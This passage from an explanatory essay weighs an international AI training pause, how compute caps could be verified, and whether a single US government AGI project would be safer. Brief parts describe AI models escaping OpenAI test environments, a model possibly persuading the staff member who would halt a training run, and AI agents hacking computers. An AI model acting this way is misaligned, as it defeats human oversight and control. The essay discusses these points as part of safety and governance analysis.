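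But inspectors usually get more than one chance. Suppose they have a 50% chance of exposing a secret project each quarter. They would catch 94% of projects that take a year but only 75% of those that take six months. If the gain from cheating were ten times the loss from being caught, these inspections would deter the year-long project but not the six-month one.

The inequality describes a state that wants to win. Another state might want to stop and keep going only because it expects its rival to race. The difference shows up if we give each outcome an invented score:

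| What the state does | Its rival races | Its rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win: races | 2 | 12 |
| Wants to win: stops | 0 | 10 |
| Fears the technology: races | 2 | 6 |
| Fears the technology: stops | 0 | 10 |

The state that wants to win scores two points more by racing than by stopping, whatever its rival does, so only a penalty will stop it. The fearful state scores best when both stop, so it will stop without any threat of punishment if it thinks there is a better than one-in-three chance that its rival will too. For this state G is negative, because even undetected cheating would leave it worse off. It needs inspections mainly to reassure it that its rival has stopped.

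Scher and colleagues count on leaders becoming fearful once they understand the danger, and they call the incentive to cheat illusory. Their plan also includes military threats against leaders who remain unconvinced. Neither government can be sure whether the other is convinced, and a change of leader could change either government's view.

In Gan's model of two rival countries, a pause can hold if each country gains at least as much from the pause as it must spend on monitoring to deter the other from cheating. Even then, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too. Good monitoring therefore doesn't guarantee that the countries will start a pause.

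The model includes only the money and staff needed for monitoring. But Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's military secrets. A data centre that serves both companies and an army would raise this problem.

### What inspectors could find

New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could probably follow most new chips from the factory to a registered data centre.

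Chips that owners already have are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched just 15% of the total to particular buildings, but it searched only for large, visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

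Satellites can usually spot a data centre by its large cooling equipment if it draws more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100 chips. The evidence for that figure is thin because it comes from one study, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who deliberately hides a site may evade them.

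A low cap is much harder to police than a high one. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, facilities of different sizes would reach their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, or the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in two other proposals, in these times:

| Size in H100s | Can outsiders find it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Rarely, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
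| 1,000 | With difficulty, since its cooling looks like a hotel's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Nearly always, though a hidden one is possible | 3 hours | 4 months |

A hidden facility with 1,000 chips could break the lower cap on training compute in less than two weeks. Breaking the higher cap within a year would take more than 30,000 chips, which are far harder to hide. But the higher cap lets everyone train openly with a thousand times as much compute. Negotiators faced a similar choice in 1963, when they left underground explosions out of a nuclear test ban because they could not reliably detect them.

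One training run just above the lower cap would not produce superintelligence, since DeepSeek-V3 took more compute than that. A secret programme to overtake the rest of the world would need many runs, a large staff and probably years of work, which would give spies and whistleblowers more to notice. Inspectors are therefore more likely to miss a small breach than a large programme, at least while dangerous models need a lot of compute.

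### How a fixed cap weakens

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, after three years a developer that stayed within a fixed cap could train a model that would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the figure would be 216. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven in one step, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

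An agreement can provide for lowering the cap as methods improve. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would let an international agency do this. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

As the cap falls, violations soon become hard to detect. To cancel out three years of threefold annual gains, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. If the registration limit fell in proportion, it would drop from 16 H100s to less than one. States would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

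A pause would also slow the research that weakens the cap. The threefold rate comes from years in which companies competed hard and spent heavily on AI. Companies that could no longer use better methods to train larger models would pay for less research, and the draft's ban would stop much of the rest. Nobody knows how far the rate would fall. If efficiency rose by half each year instead of tripling, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 3.4 times the original compute after three years, and lowering the cap to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP would offset that gain.

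The research ban keeps the cap useful, but it is the part of the draft that states could verify least confidently, because inspectors cannot count ideas as they count chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough to interview and keep in touch with, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A small group with ordinary computers could also develop a new approach that needs far less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check a research ban and acknowledges that such work could show people how to evade one.

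### Compute that builds up during a pause

Developers might stop training while chip factories keep running. Unused computing power would then build up, creating a compute overhang that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

Gan's assumptions can show the size of the effect. He supposes that compute doubles every six months, pause or no pause, and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. If a developer is 12 months of full-speed work away from a dangerous capability and pauses for two years, it restarts with 16 times as much compute and works four times as fast. It then reaches the capability in a little under four months.

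The two-year pause still delays the capability by about 16 months, but researchers get four months instead of 12 to study the systems that come just before it. This matters less if safety knowledge grows steadily through the pause, as in Gan's model, because the developer then reaches every later stage knowing more than it otherwise would. But if researchers learn mainly from the newest systems, as Bostrom expects, the faster development after the pause could cancel much of its benefit.

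Extra compute also makes a pause easier to break. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. At first it would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because a leader that has stopped gives it less and less to copy. After two years of growth in compute, it would need less than six. The leader needs about seven months' warning for the deal to stay worthwhile, so the pause can last about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never have enough reason to start. Plan A's five-year pause would be too long in all these cases. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact lengths.

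The overhang argument depends on chips continuing to accumulate, which an agreement could prevent. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. If total compute stayed level, there would be no sudden jump from new hardware, and the warning time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Even without a limit, demand for chips might fall, since companies that cannot train new models need fewer of them, although the present shortage suggests that these companies would still use many chips to serve customers.

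A cap on chips would add to the economic losses from a pause, because fewer people could use existing models. States could instead let the number of chips grow and raise the training limit in small steps when the pause ended. Inspectors would then have to stay after the ban was lifted, and every developer would have to keep to the limit despite having enough chips to exceed it. Overhang, the build-up of chips that could allow a sudden jump in training after a pause, is therefore a stronger objection to a pause that expires without a plan than to one with a planned restart.

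### Earlier bans

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines, which still ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments. The moratorium was easy to follow because it lasted only months, relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public grants and the good opinion of their colleagues. Hardly any companies stood to lose money yet. In a pause, AI developers would give up billions of dollars, and many of them answer to investors rather than to fellow scientists.

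The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, has lasted much longer. It has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with inspectors, seals and over 1,400 cameras. Weapons-grade material is hard to make and easy to measure, and members receive access to civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea left the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions.

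*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that nuclear material and advanced chips are similar in being expensive, countable and made by a small number of suppliers, but notes that the IAEA works by consent and cannot enforce anything on its own. Another weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for a pause is that it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and asked mainly weaker states to hold back, whereas an AI pause would have to restrain the two strongest states. A pause would also have to meet a higher standard. Most people count the treaty as a success even though four more countries have the bomb, but Scher and colleagues think a single country with superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

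The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to launch it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which Russia admitted only in 1992. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States objected, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. Inspection is difficult partly because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

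An AI pause would at first have some of the nuclear treaty's advantages, because frontier training needs large buildings full of traceable chips. As methods improved, the pause would come to resemble the biological treaty, because developers could work at small sites with ordinary equipment and anyone could carry the knowledge across a border. The research ban would face those problems from the start.

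Nuclear inspectors also have better instruments than AI inspectors would. Under a 1987 missile treaty, they could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that no comparable measurement can reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm. A pause partly avoids this problem, since inspectors would count chips and computing operations instead of judging models. But a cap on operations would become less effective as developers achieved more with each one.

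### Verification and diplomacy in late 2026

The cruder tools for a pause already exist. States know where most of the largest data centres are, and inspectors can confirm that an operator has switched one off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when other checks are inconclusive.

The technology for finer control of chips is not ready. Ideally, a chip would report its activity in a way that its owner could not falsify, so that it could serve customers without an inspector present. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, which would not require a processor that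 both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from the record whether the activity broke a rule. A pause that began now would therefore either rely on many inspectors or leave more chips idle than its supporters would like.

Diplomacy is further behind. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). Bessent said he also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

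The channel would carry warnings about serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger a warning. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. The path to a treaty that Scher and colleagues suggest starts with hotlines and exchanges of information, so the channel could be a first step. But it would not limit training, and neither country has offered to register its chips or admit the other's inspectors.

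Both leaders returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, and the details of the channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in a panel discussion reported by VOA that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

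Access to chips is the most immediate obstacle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another as long as inspectors tracked the chips. Beijing would then have a strong reason to join, but Washington would have to give up the export controls it is using to try to preserve its lead.

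## Would a single government-led project be more careful and more secure?

A government that cannot persuade other countries to stop can still end the race among its own companies by putting them under one programme, which requires no treaty or foreign inspectors. How careful the programme would be depends heavily on its orders. The best-known American proposals are for a racing project, which would try to reach AGI before any other country. A cautious project would instead stop whenever its staff could not show that the next step was safe.

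### The case for a project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks that letting a start-up develop superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He argues that companies cannot keep Chinese spies out on their own, and that no company head should command what would be the world's most powerful weapon. In his view, a government could also use part of the country's lead to work on safety, which competing companies can do only if they coordinate.

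Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests of the newest model look ambiguous, and a three-month delay might clear them up, but an intelligence report suggests that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doubts that regulation could keep up with such decisions. He is not confident that a government would handle them well either, but he expects private companies to do worse.

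The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve, is a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Neither of the recommendation's two specific steps concerns safety. One is to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, so Congress could follow the recommendation and still leave several developers competing.

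Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that the United States will have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone recommends one. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, would help convince Washington to start it. The attack on Hugging Face came close to that, but the government responded with a voluntary accord instead of a project. His deadline has not passed, but this response is early evidence against his prediction.

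Forethought gives economic and legal reasons to doubt that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the market and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also works against monopolies, and a government can meet its military needs through ordinary contracts. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* defends Aschenbrenner's prediction by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Making a bomb depends on enriching material, which is hard to do and which a state can monitor. Advanced AI depends on huge training clusters, whereas electricity and the internet had no such bottleneck. The comparison is a good reason to think a state could take control of AI development, but a weaker reason to think it will.

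### How a government could create one

| Route | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The government pays companies to work on a joint programme | Companies can refuse, or keep competing outside it |
| Defense Production Act | The president orders companies to put the project first and directs chips to it | Courts or Congress may reject so broad a use |
| Licensing | A law requires a permit for frontier training, and only the project gets one | Congress has to pass the law |
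| Merger | Developers combine their staff and chips | Owners must agree, or a law must force them |
| Nationalisation | The state takes ownership of the companies | Compensation, and the need for authority from Congress |

Aschenbrenner expects a mixture of contracts and merger. The Defense Department might deal with AI companies as it now deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the developers and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government. He predicts that the leading developers will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge.

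The Defense Production Act would let the government apply more pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president can use it to make companies accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government reserved nearly all advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if every company stayed in private hands. The commissioners wanted the project's orders to have a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill them before others.

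The US government used the Act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). But moving an order to the front of a supplier's queue is a much smaller step than shutting down private research. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether the president could shut down private research without Congress or the courts.

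Nationalisation faces firmer limits. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even in wartime. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the state takes. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes giving the owners "$20 and bus fare", but OpenAI alone is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Public ownership would not by itself settle whether the security state should be in charge. Aschenbrenner wants it to be, whereas Ackerman wants to seize the companies partly because they are embedding themselves in it.

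### What would change inside

Merging the companies into one project would remove the domestic rivals that now discourage each company from stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that one project could set a single danger threshold for pausing, without the risk that the least careful company would gain from the pause. One order could also stop all frontier training in the country, whereas today several companies would each have to decide to stop.

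Merging projects could greatly reduce the total risk. In the earlier example, five independent projects had a total risk of 23%, against 5% for one. A merged project would increase the total risk only if it were more than four times as dangerous as one of the original five. Nobody has measured how much an order to win a race would raise a project's risk, so it is unclear whether a merged project under such an order would be safer than five separate ones.

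The project would also have more computing power than any company. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute would give it four to five times as much as the largest existing project, or about one year of progress at a growth rate of fourfold a year. If spending matched the Apollo programme's peak share of national income (0.8%, or about $244 billion a year), they think a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training and would be about two years ahead of the trend.

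They made this estimate in July 2025 and assumed strong political support. A single cluster of the necessary size would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, though they think the government could find the power. Time may be a harder limit, because developers usually make smaller trial runs before a big jump in scale, and extra money does little to shorten them. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

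A project that gains a year in this way may not spend it on safety work. A cautious project could build a given model a year early and use the time to test it, but a racing project would go straight on to the next model. Forethought expects that a government that merged its developers to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead.

Some competition would survive inside the project. If two teams want the next large training run and only one can have it, each has a reason to promise quick results and play down its model's faults. This rivalry should be less dangerous than rivalry between companies, because neither team can launch a model by itself and a director can hold both to the same tests.

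Bureaucracy may give testers more time by slowing approvals, but it may also delay repairs to known faults. A loss of variety in alignment research would be more clearly harmful, since researchers do not know which approach will work. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that the project give each promising approach its own team. This would keep some of the variety that separate companies provide, as long as the project's leaders did not drop unfashionable approaches too early.

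### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse makes seven proposals for making a government-led project safer, but takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. She bases the proposals partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and borrows practices from nuclear regulation, intelligence work and manufacturing.

| Feature | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute and whenever a listed dangerous ability appears |
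| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt a training run, and longer halts need more senior approval |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts, with legal power from Congress, approve large training runs and internal uses of new models |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety procedures and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts who do not build the AI track rivals' progress and plan for crises |
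| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future international agreement |
| Automated research plan | The project limits the authority of AI researchers and how far they may speed up its work |

The pause protocols show how detailed a workable rule has to be. A worker who sees a danger contacts one designated colleague, who stops the run. That colleague does not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. The worker might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within a few more hours. The short deadline limits the damage a saboteur could do by raising false alarms.

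The president could also order a halt immediately, for example during a diplomatic crisis. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centre to have no connection to outside networks, so the order would have to go through the designated colleague.

Warnings also need a fast route, and she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent threats. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disagreements, staff could object anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to try to resolve the dispute.

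Under the strictest proposal, the technical team must present a safety case before training starts, after the first phase of training, before internal use and before each extension of a model's access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The team can continue only if a supermajority of the board approves. Designers of nuclear reactors already have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

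AI researchers cannot yet make such an argument for systems much more advanced than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks they may still be unable to when it becomes possible to train those systems. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, which would make it both a single project and a national pause. She also wants a firm limit on how much AI can speed up the research, because work that goes 30 times faster may need 30 times as many hours of human review.

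Pressure from the government is the most obvious threat to these rules. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling the board on an existing nuclear safety board. The president appoints that board's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can be from one party. A president who believed China was about to win could still appoint less cautious members or ask Congress to change the law. The safeguards would be more credible if Congress wrote them into the law that created the project, before anyone had made a breakthrough they wanted to protect.

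Most of the seven do not require a merger. Congress could make every private developer admit auditors, present safety cases and give its staff the power to halt a run. The government could also manage the verification work and track foreign progress itself. We should therefore compare a well-run project with companies under similar rules. Its remaining advantages would be that it had no domestic rivals and had more compute.

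### Protecting the model weights

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on 12 months of research, China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. This judgement does not prove that China has stolen any particular model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research institute RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop theft by a determined state. Aschenbrenner thinks companies will need strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, secure offices and physical protection for data centres.

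A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and expertise to defend them. But Forethought expects it to attract heavier attacks sooner, before its defences are ready. Very large projects also have more buildings and employees for spies to target. If the project grew much bigger than the companies it replaced, it could be easier to get into than all of them together.

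Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from each of five companies. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. A single project would be safer unless the heavier attacks on it raised its own risk above 41%. But if government protection reduced each company's risk to 2%, the combined risk would be just under 10%, and the single project's risk would have to be lower than that to justify a merger on security grounds. These figures are invented, and the comparison favors the single project because it counts every theft equally, although a thief gains less from the fifth-best developer's weights than from the leader's.

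Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects. The government wants to keep the model weights from China whoever owns them, and it could either provide the security itself or set a high standard and leave the companies to pay. They might well pay, given how much money they stand to make. Research could also make strong security cheaper. Forethought says it has no special expertise in security, however. Several well-protected companies would also still need more guards, vetting and inspections than one.

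Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack even a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to attack a centralised one. Merging projects would therefore be more useful for limiting how many groups can make biological weapons than for protecting a lead over China.

Isolating the cluster from outside networks would protect the weights and make it harder for models to escape, as they have from OpenAI's test environments. But the project could not serve customers from an isolated cluster, so it would need to put a copy of the model somewhere less secure or keep its best model to itself.

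### The Manhattan Project as a test

The project that built the atomic bomb started slowly, as Aschenbrenner recounts. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, a government committee spent months deciding to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. For months in 1941, it ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The physicist Leo Szilard blamed officials for a delay of at least a year.

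The Manhattan Project then grew very quickly. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people and, according to Berg and Ho, took 0.4% of national income, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. Most of the workers built and ran factories for nuclear material. An AI project would spend far more of its money on chips, and Aschenbrenner expects its core research team to number only a few hundred, which would make vetting easier.

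Secrecy protected the Manhattan Project poorly. Congress funded it, but only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for, and Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied an American one. Aschenbrenner recommends that the Senate confirm the leaders of an AI project, so that Congress at least knows who is in charge.

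Theft would probably matter more for AI than it did for the atomic bomb. Soviet engineers with the stolen design still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a thief with model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that this was virtually impossible, and the Manhattan Project went ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the first test, in July 1945, as a case of leaders accepting a small risk of catastrophe. The project deserves credit for investigating the danger before the test, but its scientists could rely on known physics. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether a superintelligence would escape control. Secrecy also prevented outside scientists from checking the project's result.

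The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, before the bomb was ready, Allied investigators had found that the German programme was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, because by then the government had another use for the bomb, in the war against Japan.

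In the Franck Report and a petition by Szilard, some of the scientists objected to using the atomic bomb on Japan. A committee that advised the president consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants experts to have full votes on an AI project's board. She also wants the analysts who judge China's progress to work separately from the developers, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Even accurate intelligence would not stop the project if its leaders had found a new reason to continue, as the Manhattan Project's leaders had in 1945.

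A government AI project would start from a different position than the atomic bomb project did. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the American government started the bomb project, oversaw it throughout and understood the science. With AI, companies already have the models and most of the experts. A government would have to take over working organisations whose staff could resign, and it would depend on those staff to explain the dangers it was meant to control.

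### How far the Genesis Mission falls short

Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched that November, is meant to apply AI to science, not to build AGI.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams working on more than 20 challenges, including nuclear energy, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the larger awards would be worth $6 million to $15 million over three years. By July, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Even if the government spent all $5 billion in one year, the spending as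 a share of national income would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

Even supporters who want the mission to do more want it to pursue other goals. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that Trump direct it to cure cancer before his term ends, starting with the compute that AI developers have pledged.

The mission could still make a later AGI project easier to start. It is strengthening ties between developers and the national laboratories, and it aims to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. But Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has complained of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing. If the government wanted to train frontier models, it would have to build that capacity or take it from the companies.

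A single government project would also need dependable funding. The administration promotes Genesis, but its 2027 budget request would cut the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. The proposed cut is almost as large as the agencies' whole commitment to Genesis. An AGI project that relied on yearly budgets could face similar cuts, though multiyear contracts like those the commissioners recommended would reduce that risk.

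## How would rival states respond to a single project?

A government that makes its own developers merge can't make China stop developing AI. Aschenbrenner and other supporters of an American project expect it to lengthen the country's lead, part of which could then be used for safety work. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he also wanted Washington to use its position of strength to set up an international safety regime. Forethought points out that such plans are paradoxical, since the country speeds up now so that it can slow down later. This works only if the country still has its lead when it needs to slow down.

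### What a response does to the lead

Suppose competing American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China would reach it in 33, giving the United States a nine-month lead. A merged American project working 1.2 times as fast would take 24/1.2 = 20 months. If China's pace stayed the same, the lead would grow to 13 months. If China responded by working 1.25 times as fast, it would take 33/1.25 = 26.4 months, and the lead would shrink to 6.4 months, less than if the companies had never merged.

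The lead stays at nine months if China arrives in month 29 instead of month 33, which requires it to work about 14% faster (33/29 ≈ 1.14). This smaller speed-up offsets the project's 20% because China has more work left, so each percentage point saves it more time. If both countries worked 20% faster, the lead would shrink to 7.5 months.

| What happens | US arrival (months) | China's arrival (months) | Lead (months) |
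|---|---|---|---|
| US companies keep competing | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| Project, no response from China | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| Project, China 5% faster | 20 | 31.4 | 11.4 |
| Project, China 25% faster | 20 | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Project, China 25% faster after a year's delay | 20 | 28.8 | 8.8 |
| Project loses four months to the merger, no response | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| Project twice as fast, China 25% faster | 12 | 26.4 | 14.4 |

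All these inputs are invented, and the result depends most on how much the project speeds up its own work. Berg and Ho's estimate that pooled compute is worth about a year of progress would support the last row, where China would have to work 57% faster to hold the lead to nine months. But if reorganisation and bureaucracy use up four months, a project that works 1.2 times as fast gains nothing, even against a passive rival.

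Forethought thinks China might respond by centralising its own developers, possibly faster and more efficiently than the United States. China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought's best guess is that merging American developers into one project would intensify the race between the two countries without making the United States much more likely to reach AGI first.

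Theft could erase most of the project's lead. If spies copied the finished model's weights a month after the project completed it, and China had enough chips to run the model, the lead would be about one month, whether it would otherwise have been six months or 13.

A single project may also make rival states more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity. If the lead grows by 44%, from nine months to 13, and enmity grows by the same proportion, the leader is no safer. An announcement that the country means to dominate its rivals could plausibly raise enmity that much.

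### China's lag, its chips and its intentions

The nine-month lead is an assumption. Scher and colleagues put China's lag at about six months in 2025, and McGuire said in 2026 that China is close behind but gave no figure. The exact length of the lead has little effect on the break-even point, which would be 15% for a six-month lead and about 11% for an 18-month lead.

China's supply of chips affects the result more. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a 14% speed-up takes about 1.3 times as much compute as before, and a 57% speed-up takes about 2.5 times as much. China might give its leading developer the extra 30% by pooling chips that several companies now hold. Reaching 2.5 times would be far harder under strict export controls. The argument that China could not match an American project is therefore strong if the project makes a large leap and weak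 if it gains only a few months.

Chips also limit what a country can do with a model once it has one. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, partly through theft. He thinks they will be limited mainly by how much computing power they have to adapt and run AI systems. If so, export controls might let the United States run more AI workers than its rivals even after it had lost its lead in capability.

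American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But the Commerce Department tightened controls in November 2026. If the government merged its developers to stay ahead of China, selling China advanced chips would undermine that goal by helping it catch up.

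China may not be racing towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no clear sign of a race in China's public statements or actions, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which have a commercial interest in exaggerating the threat from China. But China's public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme, and China could start racing if it came to believe that the United States was doing so.

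A single project's lead over China depends partly on how much China could speed up in response. If China already works as fast as its chips allow, it could speed up only a little. If it has so far treated superintelligence as a minor goal, it could speed up a great deal by moving chips and researchers from other work. So if China isn't racing now, there is more reason to worry about provoking it.

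China would also find it hard to tell a cautious project from a racing one. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and both end up arming. A government might set up a project mainly to impose safety rules on its companies, but to China it would look like a rival's security services gathering chips and scientists under their control.

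### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that they make a race extremely dangerous. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The case for racing needs both, because a country could accept losing a race for a small advantage, and rivals who did not understand what was at stake would have no reason to race.

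Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers, which a country would have to survive one after another.

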